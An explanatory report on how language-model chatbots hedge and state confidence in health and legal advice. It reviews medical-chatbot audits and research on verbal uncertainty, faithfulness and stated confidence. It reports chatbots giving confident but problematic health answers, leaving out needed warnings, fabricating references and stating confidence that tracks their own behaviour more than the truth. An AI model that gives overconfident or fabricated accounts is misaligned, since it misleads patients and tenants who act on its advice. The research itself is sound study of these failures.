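Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of leaving out warnings. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama in which answers omitted emergency precautions about miscarriage. In another case, a chatbot suggested that heartburn was likely to be benign without considering the patient's history. Heartburn usually is benign, so a hedge like "probably" would have been accurate but of little use. The chatbot should have asked about chest pain or earlier heart trouble. Researchers quoted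 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describe a similar failure in diagnosis. They say clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers".

Even outside emergencies, heavy hedging makes useful advice hard to find. If every sentence in a reply has a "may" or a "might" in it, the reader can't tell which one to worry about. OpenAI seems to regard this as a fault in its products. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI says that a February update to GPT-5.2 Instant put the most important information first more reliably in answers to people seeking advice, and that a March update, GPT-5.3 Instant, reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting caveats is compatible with cutting overconfident wording only if the caveats removed are useless. The notes give no figures on that, so a developer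 who moves to a newer model should check that it still includes warnings about doses and deadlines.

### Five chatbots and 250 health questions

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues audited five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) by asking each one 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all health topics where misinformation is common. BMJ Open published the results in April 2026. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm, according to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

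By that standard, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from a University of Minnesota news service, reports that 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, which typically required the chatbot to produce a list, while closed questions often had one correct answer. Most real-life questions are open-ended, so this result is worrying for anyone who judges a chatbot by its multiple-choice test scores.

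The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats or disclaimers. They refused two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments, and both refusals came from Meta AI.

Whether the chatbots should have hedged more depends on the question. One question quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* is whether 5G causes cancer. A reply that it "probably doesn't, but experts disagree" would express more doubt but be worse, because it presents a fringe claim as an open scientific question. The raters paid particular attention to this kind of false balance. Another question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. Hedging the amount wouldn't fix an answer to that, because the problem is the assumption that people should drink it at all. Caveats would have been more useful where an answer was right for most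 people but dangerous for some. A low overall number of caveats doesn't show how often the chatbots left out caveats of that kind.

The audit probably overstates how often today's chatbots give bad health advice. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of problematic answers. The models are also old. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the audit tested ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022, and versions of the other four chatbots from the second half of 2024.

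Real patient questions also produce many bad answers, though. Draelos and colleagues rated four chatbots' replies to patients seeking medical advice. As *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarizes their results, the share of problematic replies ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. These models are no longer the newest either. But if even 1 reply in 20 is unsafe, it is worth designing replies so that readers check the dangerous part.

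It also matters what source the reader checks the answer against. In the BMJ Open audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, and the median reference list scored 40% for completeness. The rosacea comparison found the same problem in newer models. Depending on the set of questions, 18.2% to 50% of the references from ChatGPT-5.2 were fabricated, as were 10% to 58.3% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. "See the sources below" is therefore a poor next step when a model is answering from memory. It is better to point the reader to something that exists independently of the model's answer, such as a drug packet, a court summons or a pharmacist's phone line.

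The audit also rated every chatbot's answers as difficult to read, at about a college graduate's reading level. The people who most need a hedge may not understand one written at that level. "Contraindicated in renal impairment" and "don't take this if you have kidney disease" give the same warning, but many readers would act only on the second.

### Words and numbers for risk

Much sensitive advice is about how likely something is, such as a side effect, a tax audit or the loss of a deposit. A writer has to choose between a word like "rarely" and a number like "about 1 in 100".

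Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether language models can choose words that fit a probability. To imitate the output of a statistical model, they drew 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, clustered around a central value. They gave these estimates to nine language models, each of which picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers combined ten central values with ten degrees of precision and set the task in six contexts, including cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations.

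Their calibration score measures order by comparing cases that a model described with different phrases and counting how often the stronger phrase went with the higher number. The score drops if the model left some of the seven phrases unused. The maximum score is 1.

GPT-5.4 scored highest on order when describing likelihood, with 0.96, followed by Qwen3-32B with 0.78. GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrase every time it saw the same estimates. Its choices differed from what experts mean by the phrases by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models. Seven of the nine models were small, and the open ones among them had at most about eight billion parameters, so these gaps may reflect model size more than they reflect language models in general.

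All nine models did badly on certainty, with none scoring above 0.40. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and Gemma3-4B scored 0.07. The models tended to write "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the estimates. Giving them the exact central value and precision of each prediction didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with expressing certainty rather than with working it out.

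That conclusion may be too harsh, because the test predictions were all fairly precise. The researchers generated them from beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability, with a precision setting between 50 and 950. At a central value of 0.55, the lowest setting puts the probability within about 14 percentage points either way, and the highest within about 3. "Completely uncertain" doesn't fit any prediction in that range, yet models lost points for never using the phrase. Calling all of these predictions "somewhat certain" would not be an obvious mistake. GPT-5.4's score also rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the distribution, which suggests that the scoring method caused part of the problem.

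A strong model can probably turn a known 8% into suitable words. But a phrase like "somewhat uncertain" is a bad way to tell readers how reliable the 8% is, and a range such as "between 5 and 12 in 100" would be better.

Even a well-chosen word can mislead readers who understand it differently. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research on risk communication which found that numbers are precise but people with weak math skills often misread them, while words are easier to grasp but mean different things to different people. European drug leaflets deal with this by giving the words fixed meanings. A "rare" side effect, for example, affects up to 1 in 1,000 people. A reader who thinks "rare" means 1 in 50 will be far too worried, and someone who sees "rarely" in a chatbot's reply can't know which definition applies.

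A frequency is better than "rarely" when it comes from a source the reader can look up, when the people in that source resemble the reader, and when the size of the number would affect the decision. "About 1 in 100 people in the trial had this side effect, according to the leaflet" names a source and lets the reader judge whether the people in the trial resemble them. The frequency should include a time period if the risk builds up, since 1 in 100 per year is very different from 1 in 100 over a lifetime. If the model has no source, "rarely" is more honest than a made-up number, and telling the reader where to find the number is better still.

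Such a frequency also differs from a stated confidence. "1 in 100 people get this side effect" is a claim about patients that someone can check against the trial, while "I'm 99% sure you won't get it" is a claim about the model's own certainty, which the reader can't look up.

Words like "may" also lead readers to confuse the size of a risk with the strength of the evidence for it. "This may cause cancer" could mean that the effect is proven but small, or that it is unproven but large if real. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recount that many people were alarmed because they mistook a judgment about the evidence for one about the size of the risk. Using a separate sentence for each avoids this confusion: "The link is well established. It would raise your risk from about 5 in 100 to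 about 6 in 100."

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes guidance on expressing doubt. The rule of thumb in the October 2025 version was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Models were to consider how uncertain they were and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and to be more explicit about doubt when the stakes were high.

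This is close to the view of hedges as prompts for caution, since it ties them to the reader's behavior. OpenAI also asked models to express their uncertainty in ordinary phrases, not numbers, unless a user or developer requested numbers. The more useful of its suggested phrases, such as "if my information is up to date" and "if my sources are correct", show the reader what to check, while "I think" and "it might be" show only that there is some doubt.

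The Spec's list of causes of uncertainty overlaps with the four reasons above. It covers gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions that nobody can answer, and predictions about the future. The Spec treats values separately. When a user asked for an opinion, OpenAI wanted the model to present its answer as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. This is the same distinction as between a doubtful fact and a choice that belongs to the man with the knee.

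When facts were missing, models were usually supposed to attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, but to ask first if a wrong assumption would do too much harm. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI prefers that the model say the label is hard to make out and ask for the name of the drug. Both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen count as violations. A hedged guess would be risky too, because someone in pain might take the pill anyway.

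The Spec was looser than the procedure above about where to put the doubt. A model that was uncertain about a significant part of its reply could add a qualifier near that part or at the end. In advice on doses or deadlines, the end is usually the wrong place, because a reader may stop once she finds the number she wanted.

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, and decisions depend on those differences. As with blanket hedging, whether a hedged answer is better than none depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does.

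OpenAI's ranking also treats every hedged wrong answer alike. A tenant who is wrongly told "probably 30 days, but call the clerk today to confirm" will learn the real deadline that afternoon if he calls. He could be better off than if the chatbot had declined to answer, since he might then have done nothing. So a wrong answer with a good next step can be better than no answer, although it comes lower in the ranking.

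OpenAI has since revised the Spec. In August 2026 it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions like the one about raw milk. A larger rewrite followed on October 29. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version is organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. It also changes some default behaviors and drops most of the detailed guidance on style, so the advice about phrases and percentages may no longer apply.

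Written guidance also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems toward, and present tests of how well its models comply.

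## Whether hedging words follow the model's uncertainty

A model can follow guidance such as OpenAI's and hedge often, yet hedge answers it would repeat every time and not hedge answers it would change if asked again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, first defined this problem in a way researchers could measure. They call a reply faithful if the confidence of its wording matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked the question repeatedly.

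### Scoring a single reply

Suppose a man asks a model how much ibuprofen he can take in a day without a prescription, and it answers 1,200 mg. To measure answer agreement, a researcher asks the same question ten more times. Six answers are 1,200 mg, three are 3,200 mg and one is 2,400 mg. Four of the ten contradict the original reply, so the model's confidence in that reply is 0.6. Yona and colleagues did the same calculation with 20 samples per question.

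The score also needs a figure for decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim going only by its wording. In practice a second language model assigns this figure after seeing a few examples. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, and a reply with several claims gets the average. With confidence at 0.6 and some plausible values for decisiveness, three versions of the reply would score as follows:

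| Reply | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "The limit is 1,200 mg a day." | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "It's probably 1,200 mg a day." | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "It might be 1,200 mg a day, but I'm really not sure." | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The formula penalizes too much hedging as well as too little, but it does not measure whether the answer is true. The limit on American packets is 1,200 mg, while 3,200 mg is a maximum for patients under a doctor's supervision. A model that answered "3,200 mg" all ten times without hedging would get a perfect score, and the man could take almost three times the packet limit.

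Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes". On their account, "I am confident" from a faithful model means that it would probably give the same answer if asked again, though most readers would take it to mean more. Even perfectly faithful hedges could flag errors only as well as answer agreement does. The paper cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task.

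### Scoring a whole model

Averaging the scores of all replies would give too high a score to a model that always sounds certain if the questions were easy enough that its answers seldom varied. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten groups by confidence, average the scores within each group, and give the ten groups equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then gets about 0.5 on any set of questions, and they use this score as the baseline.

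A model can easily beat that baseline without being faithful. Suppose it opens every answer with the same hedge, which readers take to mean even odds. Its decisiveness is always 0.5, so the gap is at most 0.5 and averages 0.25 across the ten groups. The model scores 0.75, although its hedges carry no information about which answers vary. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has stopped sounding certain about everything.

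### With and without instructions to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on PopQA, which asks about mostly obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their answers varied a good deal. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. The models hedged some answers they would have repeated and didn't hedge some they would have changed, so decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

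The scoring may partly explain that weak correlation. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked the 2024 method of rating decisiveness against human ratings of hedging phrases and found a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own method. But the finding that models don't hedge by default hardly depends on the rating method, and they found much the same with better ratings. Across 16 models and ten datasets, average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty. Even with the best of four such instructions for each dataset, average scores ran from 0.50 to 0.62.

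Readers may care less about faithfulness than about whether hedged answers are wrong more often. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, using SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They trained a small model on human ratings to turn each reply's wording into a confidence score, counted refusals as zero confidence, and calculated how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

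| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

One added instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's wording quite informative but barely improved GPT-5's. The larger model in the GPT-5 family also did worse than the smaller one, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model hedges better. These models date from 2025, and their successors need new tests.

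### Accuracy by phrase

Faithfulness scores are based on how people interpret each phrase, which may be unfair to models. If a model used "fairly certain" only when it had a 65% chance of being right, a developer could record that figure and translate the phrase for readers, even if people took "fairly certain" to mean 80%.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether such a translation would be reliable. For each phrase, they measured the share of answers containing it that were right. GPT-4o, for instance, used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana can get a virus, and 20 of those answers (64.5%) were right. With so few answers, the long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%.

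They made a table of these figures for each of seven models on each of seven datasets, which covered arithmetic, medicine, law and general knowledge, and used each table to predict accuracy on new questions. The average ECE was 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset and 17.7 when they came from a different one. Asking the models for a number instead gave 16.6, and for GPT-4o this did better than the table even on the table's own dataset. So a table made on trivia questions would be a poor guide to what "fairly certain" means in answers about leases.

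The ranking of phrases by accuracy was also unstable, so if "quite sure" was more accurate than "probably" on one dataset, it often wasn't on the next. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relation. A phrase's accuracy mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. We would expect this if the phrases add little information, because most answers on an easy dataset are right whatever phrase comes with them.

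Liu, Zong and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 model-dataset combinations had any phrase with accuracy below 10%. This criticism is less convincing because several of the datasets consist of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question should be right about half the time, however unsure it is.

### The same phrases and the model's own agreement

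A hedging phrase could reliably mark answers that vary, but the accuracy of those answers could still differ between datasets because the model knows more about some subjects than others. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoided this problem by using answer agreement instead of accuracy. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to answer briefly and, when uncertain, use at most one hedge per sentence. For each phrase that a model used at least ten times, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it.

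These averages also predicted confidence better on the same dataset than on others. Across the 13 models, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.12 on the same dataset and 0.20 on different ones. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The level of confidence a phrase indicates therefore depends on the subject matter, even when the measurement ignores whether the answers are correct.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges aren't necessarily the most useful. The confidence behind its phrases varied by only about 8% of their average, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. If "possibly" and "almost certainly" both go with a confidence near 0.9, a table of phrases will predict confidence well, but a reader will learn little from the choice of phrase.

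For four of the five models that Liu and Cohan report in detail, much of the stability in the order of the phrases came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so whether a model hedges at all is more informative than which hedge it uses. With "no hedge" included as one of the phrases, the order was far more stable than in the earlier study, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. When Liu and Cohan took "no hedge" out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The fifth model, the small Qwen3-1.7B, kept its order.

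### MetaFaith: changing the prompt

The cheapest remedy is a better instruction. MetaFaith, the method that Liu, Yona and colleagues propose, borrows from research on metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking. It needs no access to the model's internals and works in three steps:

1. The developer gives a strong language model a "master" prompt that describes a strategy for expressing uncertainty.
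2. That model writes one or more candidate instructions that follow the strategy.
3. The developer uses one of them as the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question, and adds a plain request to hedge when uncertain.

The most successful strategy told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedging phrases. Across ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common sense, this raised a model's average score by up to 0.30 over no instruction and by up to 0.24 over the plain request, while accuracy stayed about the same. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time. The same instruction worked across all the datasets, so a developer wouldn't have to write a new one for each subject.

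It is less clear whether the models hedged more on the answers they were unsure about. In the detailed results for PopQA, the four models scored between 0.63 and 0.75 with the best strategy, and a model that put the same middling hedge on every answer would also score 0.75. Keeping the hedging phrases but removing the claim about self-awareness still produced between half and four-fifths of the gain, so much of the improvement may come from giving models words for expressing doubt.

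Liu and Cohan provide more direct evidence for this suspicion. They tried a metacognitive prompt on four models, and in all four the confidence levels behind different phrases moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the average. The prompt may still help readers by making models sound less certain overall, but it seems to make the choice of phrase less informative.

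The gains also fail to carry over to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the wording of individual steps in that working across seven models and five datasets. Prompts that had helped ordinary models largely failed, and training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful. Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's hedging, but they judged final answers against the truth, so the two results are compatible.

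Gani and colleagues also found that the result depends on how one measures confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.82 when measured from its internal activations, 0.70 by resampling its steps and 0.61 from token probabilities. A hedge that matches one of these figures may be too weak or too strong for another.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning: changing the model

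Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, went further and retrained the model. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds training examples out of the model's own answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step, because at least 98% of the answers contained only one.
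3. For each claim, calculate the share of the other samples that don't contradict it.
4. Look up a hedge for that share in a table based on studies of how people read such phrases. A share between 0.55 and 0.70, for example, becomes "likely".
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge worked into the sentence, or add the hedge at the end.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers, which means they trained it further on this smaller, specialized set. This doesn't require correct answers, because the aim is to have the model report its uncertainty without changing its knowledge. Generating the data from about 5,700 PopQA questions took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on a single high-end processor. The trained model hedges in one pass, without the ten samples.

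The version that works hedges into the sentence did best. For OLMo2 13B, an open model, the results were:

| Questions | Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | Faithfulness, told to hedge | Faithfulness after tuning | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

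The tuned model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant hedge would get, but its hedges varied widely, from "impossible" on 34% of the PopQA answers to "certain" on 2%. Assigning the same hedges at random would have scored only about 0.63. The rest of the score must come from roughly matching the hedges to the model's uncertainty, which makes this better evidence of faithful hedging than anything reported for MetaFaith.

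The gains carried over from PopQA to two other sets of questions, though accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points. Tao and colleagues got a similar result with a related method. They trained Qwen3-8B on hedged answers to 200 SimpleQA questions, and the AUROC of its hedges on Natural Questions rose from 0.50 to 0.73. But all of these are short factual questions with short answers. Eikema and colleagues say their extra datasets are not strictly a new domain, and neither team tested long answers about symptoms or court deadlines, which may contain a dozen claims.

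The hedges would also need rewording before anyone used them for advice. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, the name it had just come up with. The phrase roughly matches the model's uncertainty, since the model named someone else in three of five further samples. But a reader would think the model had evidence against Elsley, when it was guessing. In drug advice, "it is impossible that the limit is 3,200 mg" would sound as if the limit were known to be lower. "I'm guessing" would be clearer, and changing the phrases should be easy, because a second set of hedges worked just as well in training.

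### What "fairly sure" means in one reply

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that it is "fairly sure" he has 30 days to answer an eviction case. He can't turn that into a percentage, because he has no record of how often the model was right when it used the phrase. Even a developer with such a record would be off by about 18 percentage points on average with an unfamiliar kind of question. The tenant also shouldn't read much into the choice of "fairly sure" over "probably". At most, the hedge suggests that the model would be more likely to change this answer than one it stated flatly. He should check the summons whether or not the model hedges, and the hedge gives him one more reason to do so.

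If the chatbot had said "You have 30 days" without a hedge, the tenant would usually have learned even less about his chances. The models in the 2024 tests never hedged under an ordinary prompt, so an unhedged answer from them was no sign of certainty. A missing hedge is informative only if the model hedges its less certain answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did to some extent when told to. The tenant can't tell whether his chatbot does this, because it depends on the model and on a system prompt he probably can't see.

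He could ask again in several new chats. If the replies range from 5 days to 30, he knows not to rely on any of them. If they all give 30 days, an answer without hedging matched the model's low uncertainty, but the deadline on his summons could still be 5 days.

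## What a model's stated confidence reflects

The tenant could also ask the chatbot for a percentage for how confident it is in the 30-day deadline. If the answer is 85%, he will probably read that as the chance that the deadline is right. There are at least three accounts of what such a number reflects.

On the evidence account, the stated 85% reflects how strongly the question and what the model learned in training support 30 days over other deadlines. On the readiness account, it reflects how strongly the model tends to keep the 30-day answer when it could withdraw it. On the imitation account, 85% is just the kind of number people write after a statement like this one.

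These accounts overlap, since strong evidence should make a model more likely to stand by an answer, and a model can only have learned what "85%" means from human writing. But they lead to different predictions. If stated confidence reflects the evidence, it should be lower when the evidence is weak, and so lower on most wrong answers. If it reflects how likely the model is to stand by an answer, it should predict whether the model will withdraw the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If it mostly imitates how people usually talk about confidence, it should hardly depend on the question.

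### The early results

The first results favored the evidence account. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews several of them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether a given answer was correct and took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that fine-tuning could get a model to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that the stated confidence of chat models was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

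Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that language models' stated confidence tends to be too high, and suggested that the models may be copying how people talk about certainty.

Comparing stated confidence with accuracy can't show which account is right, because a model's readiness to stand by an answer may also rise and fall with its accuracy. To separate readiness from evidence, researchers also have to record what the model does with the answer afterwards.

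### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted such an experiment from research on animals. In the original, a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, gave language models a similar task in three steps:

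1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It either picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gives a number from 0 to 100.
3. In another call, it sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know."

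The request for a rating doesn't mention the later choice, and the prompt for the choice doesn't include the rating. So if the ratings and choices are correlated, it can't simply be because the model read its own rating and acted on it.

Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence signal. The AUROC for correctness is the familiar one. The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model committed to has higher confidence than one it withheld. The decision-truth gap is the second minus the first:

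decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that the signal predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

The first test had four models answer questions from two datasets without reasoning. The datasets were SimpleQA, rewritten with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a set of science questions with ten options. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median gap was +0.13 for labelled confidence. It was +0.20 for numeric confidence, excluding one combination in which Gemma 4 answered "100" almost every time, and +0.018 for token probability, which was not reliably different from zero.

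The results for SimpleQA show how much the models differed:

| Model | Labels: correctness | Labels: abstention | Labels: gap | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention | Token probability: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
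| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

(Kumaran calculated the gaps before rounding.)

Both kinds of stated confidence were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the two datasets, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 for labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability.

That weakness explains most of the difference between the gaps. Averaged over the eight combinations, labels predicted abstention about as well as token probability did, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. For correctness, labels averaged 0.59 and token probability 0.71. So the gap shows that stated confidence is a much worse guide to the truth than to the model's behavior, not that it predicts behavior unusually well.

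Confidence ratings, whether labels or numbers, carried some information about the decision to abstain that token probability lacked. When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict abstention, the better of the two ratings alone accounted for a median of 34% of what the signals could explain, and token probability alone accounted for 11%. For predicting correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87%, and the ratings added almost nothing.

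Whether a model abstains can also be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. If the tenant's chatbot were like Gemma 4, a confidence figure that reflected its readiness to answer would do very little to help him judge whether it had his deadline right.

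The prompt for the decision may have made the models abstain more, because it warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran repeated the test without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The gaps for stated confidence stayed positive in nearly every combination, so they don't depend on the warning.

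These results are compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability. The raw token probabilities of the models Kumaran tested were far too extreme. To calibrate them on a separate set of questions, Kumaran had to divide their logarithms by 3.4 to 7.8. This makes the probabilities much less extreme but mostly preserves the ranking of one model's answers by probability, and therefore the AUROC.

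### Could abstention just be a cutoff?

We would also expect a positive gap if the evidence account were true and the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below some cutoff. Suppose a model rates ten answers at 80%, of which eight are right, and another ten at 60%, of which six are right. These ratings are perfectly calibrated and based only on evidence. If the model then abstains on everything below 70%, the ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because six right answers are rated at 60% and two wrong ones at 80%. The gap is 0.38, larger than any in the experiment.

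Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the evidence from the ratings. For each model and dataset, a regression predicts the rating from the token probability. If answers with a token probability of 70% usually get a rating of 80%, and one of them gets 90%, its residual is 10 points. Kumaran argues that if ratings are only a noisy report of the evidence, the residuals should be noise and predict nothing. If ratings also contain readiness to commit, the residuals should predict abstention but not correctness.

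The results fit the readiness account. After Kumaran removed the token probabilities from the labelled confidence ratings, what remained predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. When he removed the ratings from the token probabilities, what remained still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

In several combinations, higher leftovers were associated with wrong answers. Kumaran takes this reversal as evidence against the strongest version of the evidence account, but much of it is probably an artifact. When many answers have the same rating, subtracting the part that token probability predicts leaves those answers in reverse order of token probability. In the combination where Gemma 4 nearly always answered "100", the leftovers had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, and reversed token probability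 would score about 0.20. The same artifact lowers the AUROC for abstention, so it can't explain the finding that leftovers predict abstention.

A harder problem is that a model could misjudge its evidence. If it mistakes a weak answer for a strong one, it will rate the answer highly and commit to it, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. Such misjudgments would also leave leftovers that predict abstention but not correctness. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness that affects both the rating and the decision.

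Kumaran accepts part of this point and doesn't deny that the ratings are confidence, but claims that they follow the model's behavior more closely than they follow the truth. The distinction hardly matters to the tenant, because on either reading part of the 85% reflects what the chatbot would do and is unrelated to his deadline.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran also tested four models that reason at length before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and two harder sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which has no answer options. Kumaran gave each model its own reasoning again when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to commit.

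Labelled confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16. That is close to the result for models that don't reason, even though accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%.

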